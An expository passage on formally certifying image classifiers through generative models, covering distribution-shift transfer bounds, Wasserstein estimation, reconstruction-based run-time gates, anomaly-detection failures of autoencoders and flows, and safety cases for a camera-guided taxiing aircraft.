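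By Pinsker's inequality, TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2), so a small KL divergence also gives a transfer bound. The inequality holds for either order of P and Q. In the glare example, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, but KL(Q‖P) is log(1/0.97), or about 0.03, which limits the error to about 12%, four times the true value.

### Certified accuracy under a fitted Gaussian mixture

Emmanouilidis and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to transfer certified accuracy. Their system contains no generator, only an encoder that turns each real image into a vector of 128 numbers and their distance-based classifier. They fit one Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each class, which together form a Gaussian mixture. Let P_z be the true distribution of encoded real images and Q_z the fitted mixture. If KL(P_z‖Q_z) ≤ ε, their theorem gives

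certified accuracy under P_z ≥ certified accuracy under Q_z − √(ε/2).

The loss is 10 percentage points for ε = 0.02 and 50 points for ε = 0.5. For ε = 2 it is 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. To keep the loss to one point, ε must be at most 0.0002.

The theorem takes ε as given, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues report neither an estimate of the divergence nor an upper bound on it. Their evidence that the mixture fits is Mardia's normality test, which checks a sample's asymmetry (skewness) and the weight of its tails (kurtosis). They report that every class of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passes. Passing does not bound ε, because a distribution can match a Gaussian in both respects and still be infinitely far from it in KL divergence. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each has the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis as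 a standard normal, but its KL divergence from the normal is infinite because the normal gives these three values probability 0.

Two further details weaken the result. The proof defines certified accuracy as the probability that the classifier's decision at a latent vector is certified, whether or not that decision is correct. Transferring correctness would require the divergence between the joint distributions of vectors and labels. The certified pixel radius also depends on how fast the encoder's output can change near an image. The paper estimates that rate from samples with CLEVER, and if the estimate is too low, the radius is too large.

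The encoder makes a direct check easy. One can encode held-out real images and count how many receive a correct, certified answer, without assuming anything about ε.

### Why these distances fail for a thin range

The same inequality would apply to a generator if KL(P‖Q) were small. For a GAN or the noiseless decoder of a VAE it is infinite. Let A be the generator's range, which has zero volume. Every generated image lies in A, so Q(A) = 1. If real images have a probability density over all pixels, P(A) = 0. The total variation distance is therefore 1, and the transfer bound becomes

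error under P ≤ error under Q + 1,

which is true of every classifier. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that both KL divergences are also infinite when real images lie on a thin surface of their own, unless the two surfaces align exactly.

Other distances based on overlap have the same defect. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) bounds a model's worst error over all distributions within a chosen Hellinger distance of the original. Hellinger distance also reaches its maximum of 1 when two distributions do not overlap, and a limit of 1 admits every distribution, including one made up entirely of inputs the model gets wrong.

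### The Wasserstein distance

A better measure takes account of how far apart the images are. Suppose that we pair real images with generated ones so that the real members of the pairs follow P and the generated members follow Q. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that any such pairing can achieve:

W(P, Q) = min over pairings of the mean of ‖x − x′‖.

If P is spread evenly along a line segment and Q along a parallel segment 0.05 away, then their total variation distance (TV) is 1, their KL divergence is infinite and their Wasserstein distance (W) is 0.05.

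For a classifier, the pairing must also respect labels. A generator might produce perfect images but swap the intended labels for 4 and 9, and a classifier might learn the same swap. The classifier would then make no errors on Q but misread every real 4 and 9, and W would be 0 if the pairing ignored labels. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) rules this out by making the distance between two images infinite if their labels differ. Real 4s can then be paired only with images that the generator intends as 4s. W is finite only if both distributions contain each class in the same proportion, so engineers need to sample the generated classes in their real proportions.

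Now let β be the share of generated images for which f is not certified to return the intended label at every image within pixel distance r. Deriving the repaired bound takes three steps.

1. In the best pairing, each real image x with label y has a generated partner G(z) with the same intended label.
2. If f(x) ≠ y, then either the certificate at G(z) fails or x lies more than r from G(z). Otherwise x would be inside a ball on which f provably returns y.
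3. The certificate fails for a share β of the pairs. At most a share W/r can be more than r apart, because a larger share would push the average distance above W (Markov's inequality).

Hence

error under P ≤ β + W/r.

With β = 0.05, W = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the error on real images is at most 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. With W = 0.6 and the same certificate, the bound is 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Increasing r reduces W/r but increases β, since fewer images have a large certified radius. Engineers can compute the bound for several values of r and keep the lowest, as long as each β is proved rather than estimated from one sample.

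This derivation does not use the generated images' true labels. If the generator is supposed to produce a 3 but produces an 8, the image still has to be paired with a real 3, and the mismatch tends to increase W. The derivation has no separate correction for label-changing moves.

β must cover the whole of Q. A universal certificate for a box that lets eight latent coordinates vary between −1 and 1 covers about 5% of latent draws, so β is at least 0.95 whatever happens inside the box. A proof about the generated images alone is no help either, because it has r = 0.

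For current image generators, W is probably too large for the bound to be useful. W matches every real image with generated ones, so it cannot be smaller than the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one. If that average were about 3.9, the typical distance for Wong and Kolter's corrupted CIFAR-10 images, W/r would be at least about 3.9 for a certified radius of 1.0.

Dividing by r also exaggerates the effect of images that are very far away. Suppose the 3% of runway images with glare lie at a distance of 5 from everything the generator produces. They alone contribute 0.15 to W, and with r = 0.5 they add 0.3 to the bound, ten times their actual share. The three steps above show that the uncovered share is at most β + W/r, so an exact count of uncovered images would never give a worse bound. The advantage of the Wasserstein bound is that it holds for every distribution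 within W of Q, including ones nobody has sampled.

The Wasserstein distance W₂, the square root of the smallest mean squared distance between paired generated and real samples, can give a smaller bound. Markov's inequality limits the share of pairs at least r apart to (W₂/r)². With W₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, that share is at most 0.04, which brings the total bound to 0.09.

### Certifying accuracy with random noise

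Kumar and colleagues obtain a transfer bound without certifying a radius around each image. Their classifier adds fresh random noise to every input before labelling it. If two images are close, their noisy versions have nearly the same distribution, so the classifier must be right about equally often on both. Averaging over the best pairing turns this into a statement about whole distributions. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each pixel,

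| accuracy under P − accuracy under Q | ≤ erf( W / (2√2·σ) ),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1.

With W = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.04, so if the noisy classifier is right on 95% of generated images, it is right on at least 91% of real ones. With W = 0.6 the guarantee falls to 50%, whereas β + W/r already gave no guarantee. The noise reduces accuracy, since a standard deviation of half the brightness scale hides much of an image. Engineers also have to deploy the noisy classifier, because the guarantee applies to that one. However, the guarantee doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for the network.

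They applied the theorem to CIFAR-10 classifiers, not to a generator, and certified them against shifts in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, and against attacks. For colour, they measured distance by the size of the adjustment (doubling all the red values counts as 1) and added noise to the adjustment instead of the pixels. Keeping one randomly chosen colour channel gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

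In the attack experiments, the average size of the attack's changes is an upper bound on W, because matching each original image with its changed version is one possible pairing. The attacker may change some images a lot and others not at all. Generated images come with no such pairing to real images, and Kumar and colleagues leave shifts that require a learned distance, such as weather and facial expressions, to future work.

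### Estimating the distance from samples

In high dimensions, estimating W between two distributions by computing it between a sample from each can give a badly wrong answer. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) take a normal distribution in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical vector has length 1, and prove that its distance from a sample of itself is at least 1.1 for any sample size that grows only polynomially with d. When d is large, two random vectors from this distribution are almost at right angles and therefore about √2 apart, so a new vector is rarely close to any earlier one.

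A perfect generator would then appear more than 1 away from the real data. A generator that had memorised its training images would appear almost perfect when compared with those images, although its true distance would be more than 1.

The error of a sample of N points in d dimensions generally shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), as Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026) note in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as many points, which is about a million times as many for d = 20 and about 10^236 times for a 784-pixel image of a digit.

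The relevant dimension may be smaller than the number of pixels. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) shows that GANs learn faster when the data concentrate near a low-dimensional set. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) proves a similar result for flow matching, a method related to diffusion. The leading term in its bound for a sample of n real images is n^(−1/d), where d is slightly above a measure of the data's intrinsic dimension. For d = 10, this term falls to 0.05 only with 20^10, or about ten trillion, images. The bound for the generator adds further terms and holds up to an unspecified constant, so it describes how the error shrinks with more data but doesn't give W for a particular generator.

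*Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) separates two sampling errors, one from sampling the generator and one from sampling real data. The first is at most the generator's Lipschitz constant times the error from sampling the latent distribution, so it depends on the latent dimension, and engineers can reduce it by generating more images. The second depends on the dimension of the data, and only more real images reduce it.

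*Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a finite-sample upper bound on W, but it is too loose to support a useful certificate. The bound, which holds on average over training sets, is the reconstruction error on the training images plus a term for the information that the encoder retains about them. The derivation pairs real and generated images at random instead of using the best pairing, so the bound is at least the average distance between unrelated images, even for a perfect generator. Any useful certified radius is smaller than that, since a ball of that size around one digit would typically contain other digits.

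### A bound that can be computed

Figueiredo and colleagues compute an upper limit on W from the available data. They divide the space into M cells, choose a representative point in each, and count the samples in every cell. From these counts, they use exact binomial intervals to limit each cell's true probability. They then solve an optimisation problem to find a worst-case distance over all distributions consistent with those limits. On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset with 50 measurements per record, 100 cells gave a high-confidence limit on W₂ of 0.5. Established methods, which treated each of the more than 100,000 samples as a separate point, gave a limit above 11.

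The method bounds the distance between the unknown distribution and a list of weighted points. By the triangle inequality, adding the distance from those points to the generator's distribution Q gives a bound on the distance to Q. For images, the bound is hard to make small. The method assumes that every real image in a cell is as far from the cell's representative as the cell allows, so the bound stays above the average of these distances however much data is used. Moving a digit's stroke sideways by one pixel can change the image by 6.3, so a cell that contains both versions extends more than 3 from its representative. Using smaller cells would require an enormous number of them.

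### What a GAN's training loss measures

Training a GAN involves estimating a distance between P and Q, so one might hope to read W from the loss. The Wasserstein distance has a second, equivalent definition:

W(P, Q) = max over functions D of | mean of D under P − mean of D under Q |,

where D may be any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A discriminator that satisfies this condition is one such function. The difference it finds is therefore a lower limit on W, whereas the transfer bound needs an upper limit.

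The gap between the two can be large. Arora and colleagues define the neural net distance, in which the maximum runs only over discriminators of a given size. A moderate sample is enough to estimate this distance well. But the theory behind Arora and Zhang's duplicate counts implies that a distribution with limited variety can be very close to the real one by this measure. Training on more real images does not help, because the limitation is the discriminator's size. The training loss can therefore be close to its ideal value while the generator produces little variety and W remains large.

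### Upper limits from known pairs

The average distance of any valid pairing is an upper limit on W, so the best pairing is not needed. Some tasks supply a valid pairing. Geng and colleagues' decoders, for example, produce exactly one image for each physical state, so one can pair every real image with the decoded image of the same state. An average over n independent pairs has an error proportional to 1/√n whatever the number of pixels, which avoids the slow convergence above. The typical distances Geng and colleagues report, 2.7 for the pendulum and 8.6 for the braking car, are therefore estimates of upper limits on W if the test states occur as often as they will in use. These limits are too large for a pixel radius of 1, and reducing them would take a more accurate decoder, since collecting exponentially more images would not help.

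For the taxiing GAN, one could pair each camera image with an image generated for the same position and heading, using random latent numbers. This pairing is valid, but it would often match a view of a centreline dash with one of bare runway, so the average distance between paired images could be far above W.

Pairs also let one replace W/r with an upper confidence limit on the share of pairs that are more than r apart. If 2% of pairs are more than r apart and β is 0.05, the bound is about 7%, plus an allowance for sampling error, even if a few of those pairs are extremely far apart.

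## Checking each input by its reconstruction error

A transfer bound limits the average error over the real distribution, so it gives little information about the particular image a classifier has just received. The system can check that image by looking for a certified generated image close enough to it. If it finds one, the certificate determines the classifier's answer; otherwise, the system can decline to rely on the network. Gating means accepting an input for a guarantee only if its reconstruction passes such a check.

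Conventional software usually has validation code that handles malformed input separately from the main program. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* points out that nothing guarantees a similar separation inside a neural network. A digit classifier processes a picture of a shoe with the same neurons it uses for a 7. A gate adds a separate validation step.

### The gate step by step

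Suppose engineers have proved that f classifies every image G(z) with z in Z as a 7, and have certified a radius r(z) around each of these images. For a new image x, the gate works as follows.

1. Search for a latent vector z whose image resembles x. An encoder can propose one in a single pass, and gradient steps can then reduce the distance.
2. Check that z lies in Z. If it doesn't, move it to the nearest point of Z.
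3. Compute the reconstruction distance d = ‖x − G(z)‖, in the same norm as the certified radius.
4. If d ≤ r(z), accept x.
5. Otherwise, search again from another starting point. When time runs out, refuse x and use a fallback, such as a person who reads the digit or a rule that brakes the aircraft.

Step 4 is fast if the proof established one radius ρ for the whole region, because the gate then compares d with a constant. Calculating a radius from a Lipschitz constant takes only one pass through f. Running a verifier around G(z) for every new image could take seconds or minutes, too long for a controller that steers once a second.

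For ten digits, the gate searches all ten certified regions. Regions with different labels can never both accept the same image, since f(x) would have to equal both labels. If they do, there is an error in a proof or in the software.

### Why a poor search cannot break the guarantee

If the gate accepts x, it has a vector z in Z with ‖x − G(z)‖ ≤ r(z). Then f(x) = f(G(z)) by the definition of the certified radius, and f(G(z)) = 7 by the latent-space certificate, so f(x) = 7.

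This argument does not depend on how the gate found z. Any z that passes the check is a witness, just as two factors prove a number composite no matter who proposed them. If the encoder is badly trained, the gradient search gets stuck, or an attacker misleads both, the worst result is that z fails the check and the gate refuses an image it could have accepted.

Suppose 97% of images have a witness and one search finds it 80% of the time. The gate accepts 77.6% of images. With three independent searches per image, it accepts 96.2%. The guarantee on accepted images is the same in both cases.

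The gate must use the same G and f that the verifier analysed, correctly test whether z is in Z, and round the computed distance up. It also needs a universal certificate. With a share certificate, the z found by the search could belong to the failing share. The allowance δ doesn't limit how often this happens, because the search doesn't draw z at random from the latent distribution.

### Thresholds chosen from data

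*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar procedure, Invert and Classify, as an ineffective first attempt. The procedure searches for the generated image closest to the input. If the distance between them is at least a chosen threshold η, it rejects the input. Otherwise, it classifies the generated image in place of the original.

The proof holds only if η is no larger than the certified radius. Suppose that radius is 1.2, but engineers set η to 2.0 because 95% of their validation images lie within that distance of their reconstructions. An image at a distance of 1.8 passes, but f may classify it differently from G(z). The 95% figure describes how often real images pass and doesn't constrain how f behaves between 1.2 and 2.0. Lowering η to 1.2 restores the proof, but the system then refuses more images.

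Classifying G(z) instead of x could also make the answer depend on where the search started, since one search might end at a generated 4 and another at a generated 9, both within η of the input. The certified gate uses f(x), which is the same whichever witness the search finds.

Engineers can still gather statistical evidence for a threshold chosen from data by testing f on randomly drawn images that pass it. That evidence does not cover images chosen by an attacker, and adaptive attacks have defeated reconstruction-based defences. With the certified gate, f will answer 7 on any image accepted for the region of 7s, but an attacker can still cause refusals or look for an accepted image that is not really a 7.

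### Which images the gate refuses

This example uses 10,000 scanned 7s and invented acceptance rates. The generator draws plain 7s well and faint ones less well, and it never draws a bar through the stem. If a bar turns eight pixels from white to black, it moves the image by a Euclidean distance of √8, or about 2.8, well beyond a radius of 1.2.

| Kind of 7 | Images | Acceptance rate | Refused | Share of all refusals |
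|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9,000 | 96% | 360 | 38% |
| Faint | 700 | 60% | 280 | 30% |
| Barred | 300 | 0% | 300 | 32% |
| Total | 10,000 | 90.6% | 940 | 100% |

Barred 7s make up 3% of the images but 32% of the refusals. Writers who bar their 7s never get the guarantee for those digits, which the overall acceptance rate of 90.6% hides. The fallback also receives a much harder mix of images than the classifier does, so engineers should test it on refused images rather than on a random sample.

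If the same system moved to a country where 80% of 7s have a bar, the acceptance rate would fall to about 19%. Operators would notice this drop without labelling any images, but a share certificate computed on generated images would not change.

With current generators, a gate might refuse nearly everything, since the reconstruction distances measured on CIFAR-10 are well above the usual certified radii.

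### What acceptance establishes

Acceptance proves that f(x) equals the region's label, but not that this label is correct for x, since a small pixel change can turn one digit into another. To reduce this risk, engineers can set the gate's threshold below the smallest distance at which they have seen the correct label change. Acceptance still proves that f(x) equals the region's label, but engineers can only test, not prove, that the correct label stays the same within the lower threshold.

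Acceptance also does not show that the generator's version of a change matches the real one. Suppose a camera photographs a road sign at noon, the gate accepts the photograph, and the certified region includes versions of the sign at dusk. The certificate then covers the dusk images that G produces. The photograph the camera takes that evening may have a colour cast or a shadow that G never produces, so it has to pass the gate separately. The noon photograph's acceptance covers only images within r(z) − d of it.

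### Why not certify the image directly

The system could run f on x, or certify a ball around x, without any generator. Accepting x at distance d guarantees a radius of r(z) − d around x, and an exact verifier applied to x would never give a smaller radius. If pixel noise is the only concern, certifying x directly is the better method.

A direct certificate, however, does not account for what x depicts. A digit classifier may label a letter K as a 7 and give the same label to every input within a large radius. The gate rejects the K unless it is close to a certified image of a 7, and people can inspect samples from that region in advance.

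The gate can also connect an image to a proof that covers more than one decision. Katz and colleagues' proof for a taxiing aircraft covers whole runs, whereas a certificate for a ball around the current camera image doesn't establish where the aircraft will be ten seconds later. If engineers extended the proof for whole runs to images within ρ of the generated ones, a gate could check at each step that the camera image is within ρ of a generated image.

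The matching image must belong to the aircraft's true position, but the network is supposed to estimate that position from the camera. A second sensor, such as satellite navigation, could limit the search to positions within its known error. For each true position, the proof would then have to allow every steering command possible at any position the sensor might not distinguish from it.

### Verifying only what a generator produces

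Most work on verification through generators uses the generative model before deployment and includes no gate. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), by Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, places a VAE's decoder in front of the network and lets each latent coordinate vary between −c and c. Existing tools can then search the joined network for counterexamples or try to prove that none exist. The review *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes this as the first method to focus both falsification and verification on the data distribution.

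Their properties concern how a clothing classifier ranks its classes. One requires the classifier to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it predicts "sneaker". The counterexamples the tools found without the decoder looked like noise, but many of those found with it resembled boots, trousers or sandals.

To measure the improvement, Toledo and colleagues passed each counterexample through a separate, larger VAE 100 times and averaged its similarity to the reconstructions. The median similarity rose from below 0.1 to above 0.6. They take this as evidence that the new counterexamples are closer to the real distribution.

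The counterexamples made with the decoder also tended to score higher than the median real test image. The decoder had two latent numbers and one hidden layer of 24 neurons, so its pictures are unlikely to be more realistic than photographs of clothing. The score seems to favour simple pictures. In a further experiment, generators with one or two latent numbers scored slightly higher than those with more, which Toledo and colleagues attribute to their images being of good quality but less varied. A generator can therefore have a high reconstruction score and poor coverage.

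None of the verifiers proved any property on the original network. With the decoder in front, one verifier, nnenum, proved 25 problems. This count includes repeated runs, because each of the 20 properties was tried five times. The proofs cover latent coordinates between −3 and 3, a range that includes 99.5% of draws when there are two coordinates.

The verifiers did not scale to a drone controller with more than 475,000 neurons, so Toledo and colleagues only searched for counterexamples. The search found violations of all ten properties without a generator, of six with a VAE, and of only two with a GAN. The controller was the same in all three cases, so how many violations the search found depended heavily on the generator. Toledo and colleagues say further work must establish whether the generative model is faithful. They use reconstruction only to score counterexamples, so none of their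 checks would stop an unfamiliar image from reaching the drone's controller in flight.

### An encoder that the verifier can invert

Hanspal and Lomuscio (*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, 2023) remove the decoder from the proof. They split the classifier into its early layers F, which turn an image into a list of features, and its remaining layers T, which turn features into an answer. They attach an encoding head e between F and T. This head is an invertible network that maps features to a latent vector of the same length. They also train a decoder, but only to shape the latent space and display counterexamples.

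The verifier takes a latent region Z, runs it backwards through e to obtain features, and then runs those features through T. If it proves that T(e⁻¹(w)) = c for every w in Z, then any real image x whose latent vector e(F(x)) lies in Z satisfies

f(x) = T(F(x)) = T(e⁻¹(e(F(x)))) = c.

This argument uses no reconstruction distance or certified radius. Hanspal and Lomuscio use the construction to ensure that a proof covers the original photographs rather than their reconstructions. The construction would also provide an exact gate, since the system would only have to check whether e(F(x)) lies in Z.

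They compared the two approaches on a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as male or female. In each of 100 queries, they checked whether the label stays constant along the latent segment between a photograph and a version of it with the head flipped. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of the decoder's images, where lower is better.

| Method | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Average time per proof | FID |
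|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder in the proof | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s | 219 |
| Deeper decoder in the proof | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s | 107 |
| ResNet-18 decoder in the proof | 0 | 42 | 58 | – | 90 |
| Invertible head, 32 latent coordinates | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s | 114 |
| Invertible head, 392 latent coordinates | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s | 102 |

The most realistic of the three decoders produced no proofs. Its average reconstruction error corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 2.8, assuming the 64 by 64 pictures have three colour channels and brightness runs from 0 to 1. A gate that accepts only inputs within a distance of about 1 from their reconstructions would therefore reject a typical photograph even with this decoder.

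The invertible-head and decoder-based methods verify different sets, so the larger number of proofs with the invertible head does not show that the classifier is more robust than the decoder-based results suggest. The head's proofs cover points on a straight line in latent space, and some of those points may not correspond to any photograph. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that a latent set may include unintended images and omit intended ones. They measured how far the encodings of real intermediate poses lie from the line and found that the distances were small for most queries. But the proof does not cover an image whose encoding is only near the line.

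An exact gate would need regions with some volume. For a 32-coordinate head, the largest boxes the verifier could prove had a half-width of 0.01, and it proved fewer than 10% of the boxes that size. If encodings followed a standard normal distribution, such a box would contain fewer than one in 10^67 of them. The gate would be sound, but it would reject practically every new photograph.

The decoder still affects the counterexamples because it is not an exact inverse of the encoder. A latent vector on which the classifier's output changes may decode to a picture that the whole network classifies correctly. Only 34% of the latent counterexamples for celebrity faces remained counterexamples after decoding, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search around each counterexample raised these figures to 100% and 92%.

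Using the classifier's own features makes the label harder to check, because many different images can share one latent vector and the decoder produces only one of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily. A standard distance in feature space separated the dogs from familiar images with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. An exact gate on such features could accept a dog into a region of cats, and the network would then label it "cat", as certified.

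### Anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well

Engineers often use reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar inputs, or anomalies, assuming that an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) reconstructs only familiar images well. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct an input well even when it is arbitrarily far from the training data.

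Their proof starts with a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply by matrices. Trained to its optimum on centred data, it reconstructs a row vector x as xVVᵀ, where the columns of V are the d perpendicular unit directions in which the data vary most. Now take any point a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

If all training points lie on a diagonal line between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a linear autoencoder can reconstruct any point (c, c) with zero error, even (1000, 1000). Networks with ReLUs can behave similarly, because their neurons may stop switching on or off beyond the edge of the data, and the network then acts as a linear map.

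Bouman and Heskes also trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent numbers on the digits 4, 5 and 7, and searched its latent space for images that it reconstructs well. One image resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction loss of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training digit had a loss of 8.47. For an autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s, a mixture of the two digits had a loss of 0.022, while every training image had a loss of at least 1.61.

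These losses are too large to be averages over pixels between 0 and 1, so they are probably sums of squared differences. If so, the odd shape is about 0.12 from its reconstruction, and the best training digit is about 2.9 from its own. With a threshold of 1.2, a reconstruction test would accept the odd shape and reject every digit in the training set.

The certified gate would also accept the odd shape if its latent vector lay in Z, because the decoder can produce the shape exactly. The proof would still be correct about f's answer, but the image has no true label to compare with that answer. Keeping Z close to the encodings of real digits would exclude the odd shape, because its latent vector lies outside the area the training digits occupy. This restriction might not exclude the mixture of 0 and 1, whose latent vector lies where the two classes meet.

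The failure occurred in only some experiments, depending on the chosen digits and the random seed. Well-reconstructed regions sometimes disappeared in one training epoch and returned in the next. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search the latent space for such anomalies before relying on an autoencoder. Reviewers of a certified region could use the same search to find images that have no label.

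### Foreign images with high likelihood

A normalizing flow reconstructs every image exactly, so its reconstruction distance cannot reveal unfamiliar ones. The flow also gives each image a probability density, and engineers could refuse images with low density. Adding this test to a certified gate cannot invalidate the proof, since it can only cause more refusals, but the test may fail to refuse unfamiliar images.

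In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They report likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's likelihood, divided by its number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
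|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The flow gave higher likelihoods to house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to images of the kinds of object it was trained on. The gap of 1.075 bits per colour value, over 3,072 colour values, corresponds to a factor of about 2^3300 in likelihood. A threshold low enough to accept most CIFAR-10 images would also accept most house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in VAEs and in PixelCNN, a model that generates an image pixel by pixel. However, a flow trained on house numbers does not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

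A flow's log-density is the sum of the latent vector's log-density and a volume term, which measures how much the flow stretches or compresses space around the image. The latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount, so house numbers had the higher total. Flows in which the volume term is the same for every image still gave house numbers higher densities. The small difference in the latent term suggests that a latent region wide enough to contain most CIFAR-10 images could also contain many house numbers.

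Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a model can assign high density to images that it never generates. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a region can have very high density and almost no probability if its volume is small enough. They illustrate this with a mixture of two clouds of points in three dimensions, one spread over a flat sheet and the other along a thin thread. If both are 1 unit wide in their long directions and 0.0005 in their short ones, and one draw in a thousand comes from the thread, the density at the thread's centre is about twice that at the sheet's centre.

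According to Kamkari and colleagues, images of house numbers can have high density but negligible probability because they vary in fewer ways than CIFAR-10 photographs. They therefore accept an image only if its likelihood is high and the model's outputs vary in enough directions around it. They report results that match or exceed the best from the same underlying models. To explain why a flow's density peaks at house numbers in particular, they cite earlier findings that flows concentrate on local correlations between pixels, which images from other datasets can share.

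A more accurate density would not necessarily solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on how the data are represented. For example, suppose we replace each measurement with the share of the population below it. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every measurement has the same density, including those that were rare before, although no information has been lost. A threshold on density therefore depends on the choice of representation as well as the data.

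Researchers have tried many corrections to likelihood scores. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists likelihood ratios and adjustments for image complexity among them, but still describes the scores' reliability as limited. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds that partly trained models in most cases detect foreign images better than fully trained ones, so a better fit to the training data does not ensure better detection.

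Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each input with a memory bank of familiar examples and disturbs it more strongly the less it resembles them. This restores the expected ranking, in which familiar images receive higher likelihoods. The ranking stayed correct even when the flow received meaningless noise instead of the image, which suggests that the comparison with stored examples, rather than what the flow has learned about images, accounts for much of the improvement.

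## Using latent-space certificates in a safety argument

A latent-space proof, a coverage test and a run-time gate each support one step in the argument that a system is safe. Regulators need the whole argument, which engineers set out in a safety case. It states a claim about the system, the evidence for it, the assumptions that connect the two, and the findings that would defeat the claim. For example, the claim that an aircraft can stop within 50 metres may rest on brake tests on dry concrete and on the assumption that the runway is dry. A measured stop of 70 metres in the rain would defeat the claim. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) describes the argument in a safety case as a chain of reasoning for why the evidence supports the conclusion.

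### A safety case for a taxiing controller

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) outlines a safety case for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The hazard is straying too far from the centreline, and the accident to prevent is running off the side of the runway. The illustrative target is at most one such accident per million taxi operations. One scenario is taxiing at 25 knots at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway. Several safeguards, or barriers, reduce the risk: a run-time monitor, backups for the controller and the perception system, redundancy, and emergency braking once the aircraft has strayed.

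A latent-space certificate could provide part of the evidence that the controller rarely strays. The table lists a proposed owner for each premise, the team that must gather the evidence and respond if someone finds a defeater.

| Premise | Evidence | Owner | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct and covers the networks on the aircraft | Agreement between two verifiers; matching checksums of the weights | Verification team | A counterexample; a software update |
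| Every camera image lies within the proof's margin of an image generated for the same position | Coverage test on recorded runs | Test team | An uncovered image |
| The recorded positions are right | Comparison with a more accurate survey | Instrumentation team | A position error larger than the proof allows |
| The aircraft moves as the equations predict | Measured paths from taxi runs | Flight-control team | A skid or a slow steering response |
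| Future operations resemble the recorded runs | Weather logs; the gate's refusal rate | Operator | New runway markings or a different camera |

The network on the aircraft may be much larger than the one in the proof. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an industrial taxiing system whose network has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Katz and colleagues verified a small network that takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. An aircraft that relies on their proof must use that small network and reduce its images in the same way.

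A safety case can also become false gradually. Denney and Pai call it practical drift when operators relax safeguards to improve performance, see no accidents, and do not notice that the risk has grown. An operator might raise a gate's threshold from 1.2 to 2.0 because the gate refuses too many images. Denney and Pai therefore attach indicators to the parts of the safety case. Each indicator combines a measured quantity, a threshold and an amount of exposure, as in one excursion in a million taxi operations.

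### Two gaps between the generator and the camera

The images in the taxiing study came from a flight simulator, so the argument has to bridge the gap between generator and simulator and the gap between simulator and camera. Let x be a camera image, s the simulator's image of the same position and conditions, and G(z) a generated image for that position. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − G(z)‖ ≤ ‖x − s‖ + ‖s − G(z)‖.

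If the simulated image is within 0.7 of the camera image and the generated image is within 0.4 of the simulated image, the generated image is within 1.1 of the camera image, so a certified radius of 1.2 is large enough. If the simulator's error is 0.9, the bound rises to 1.3 and the argument fails, though the true distance may still be below 1.2 because the two errors can partly cancel.

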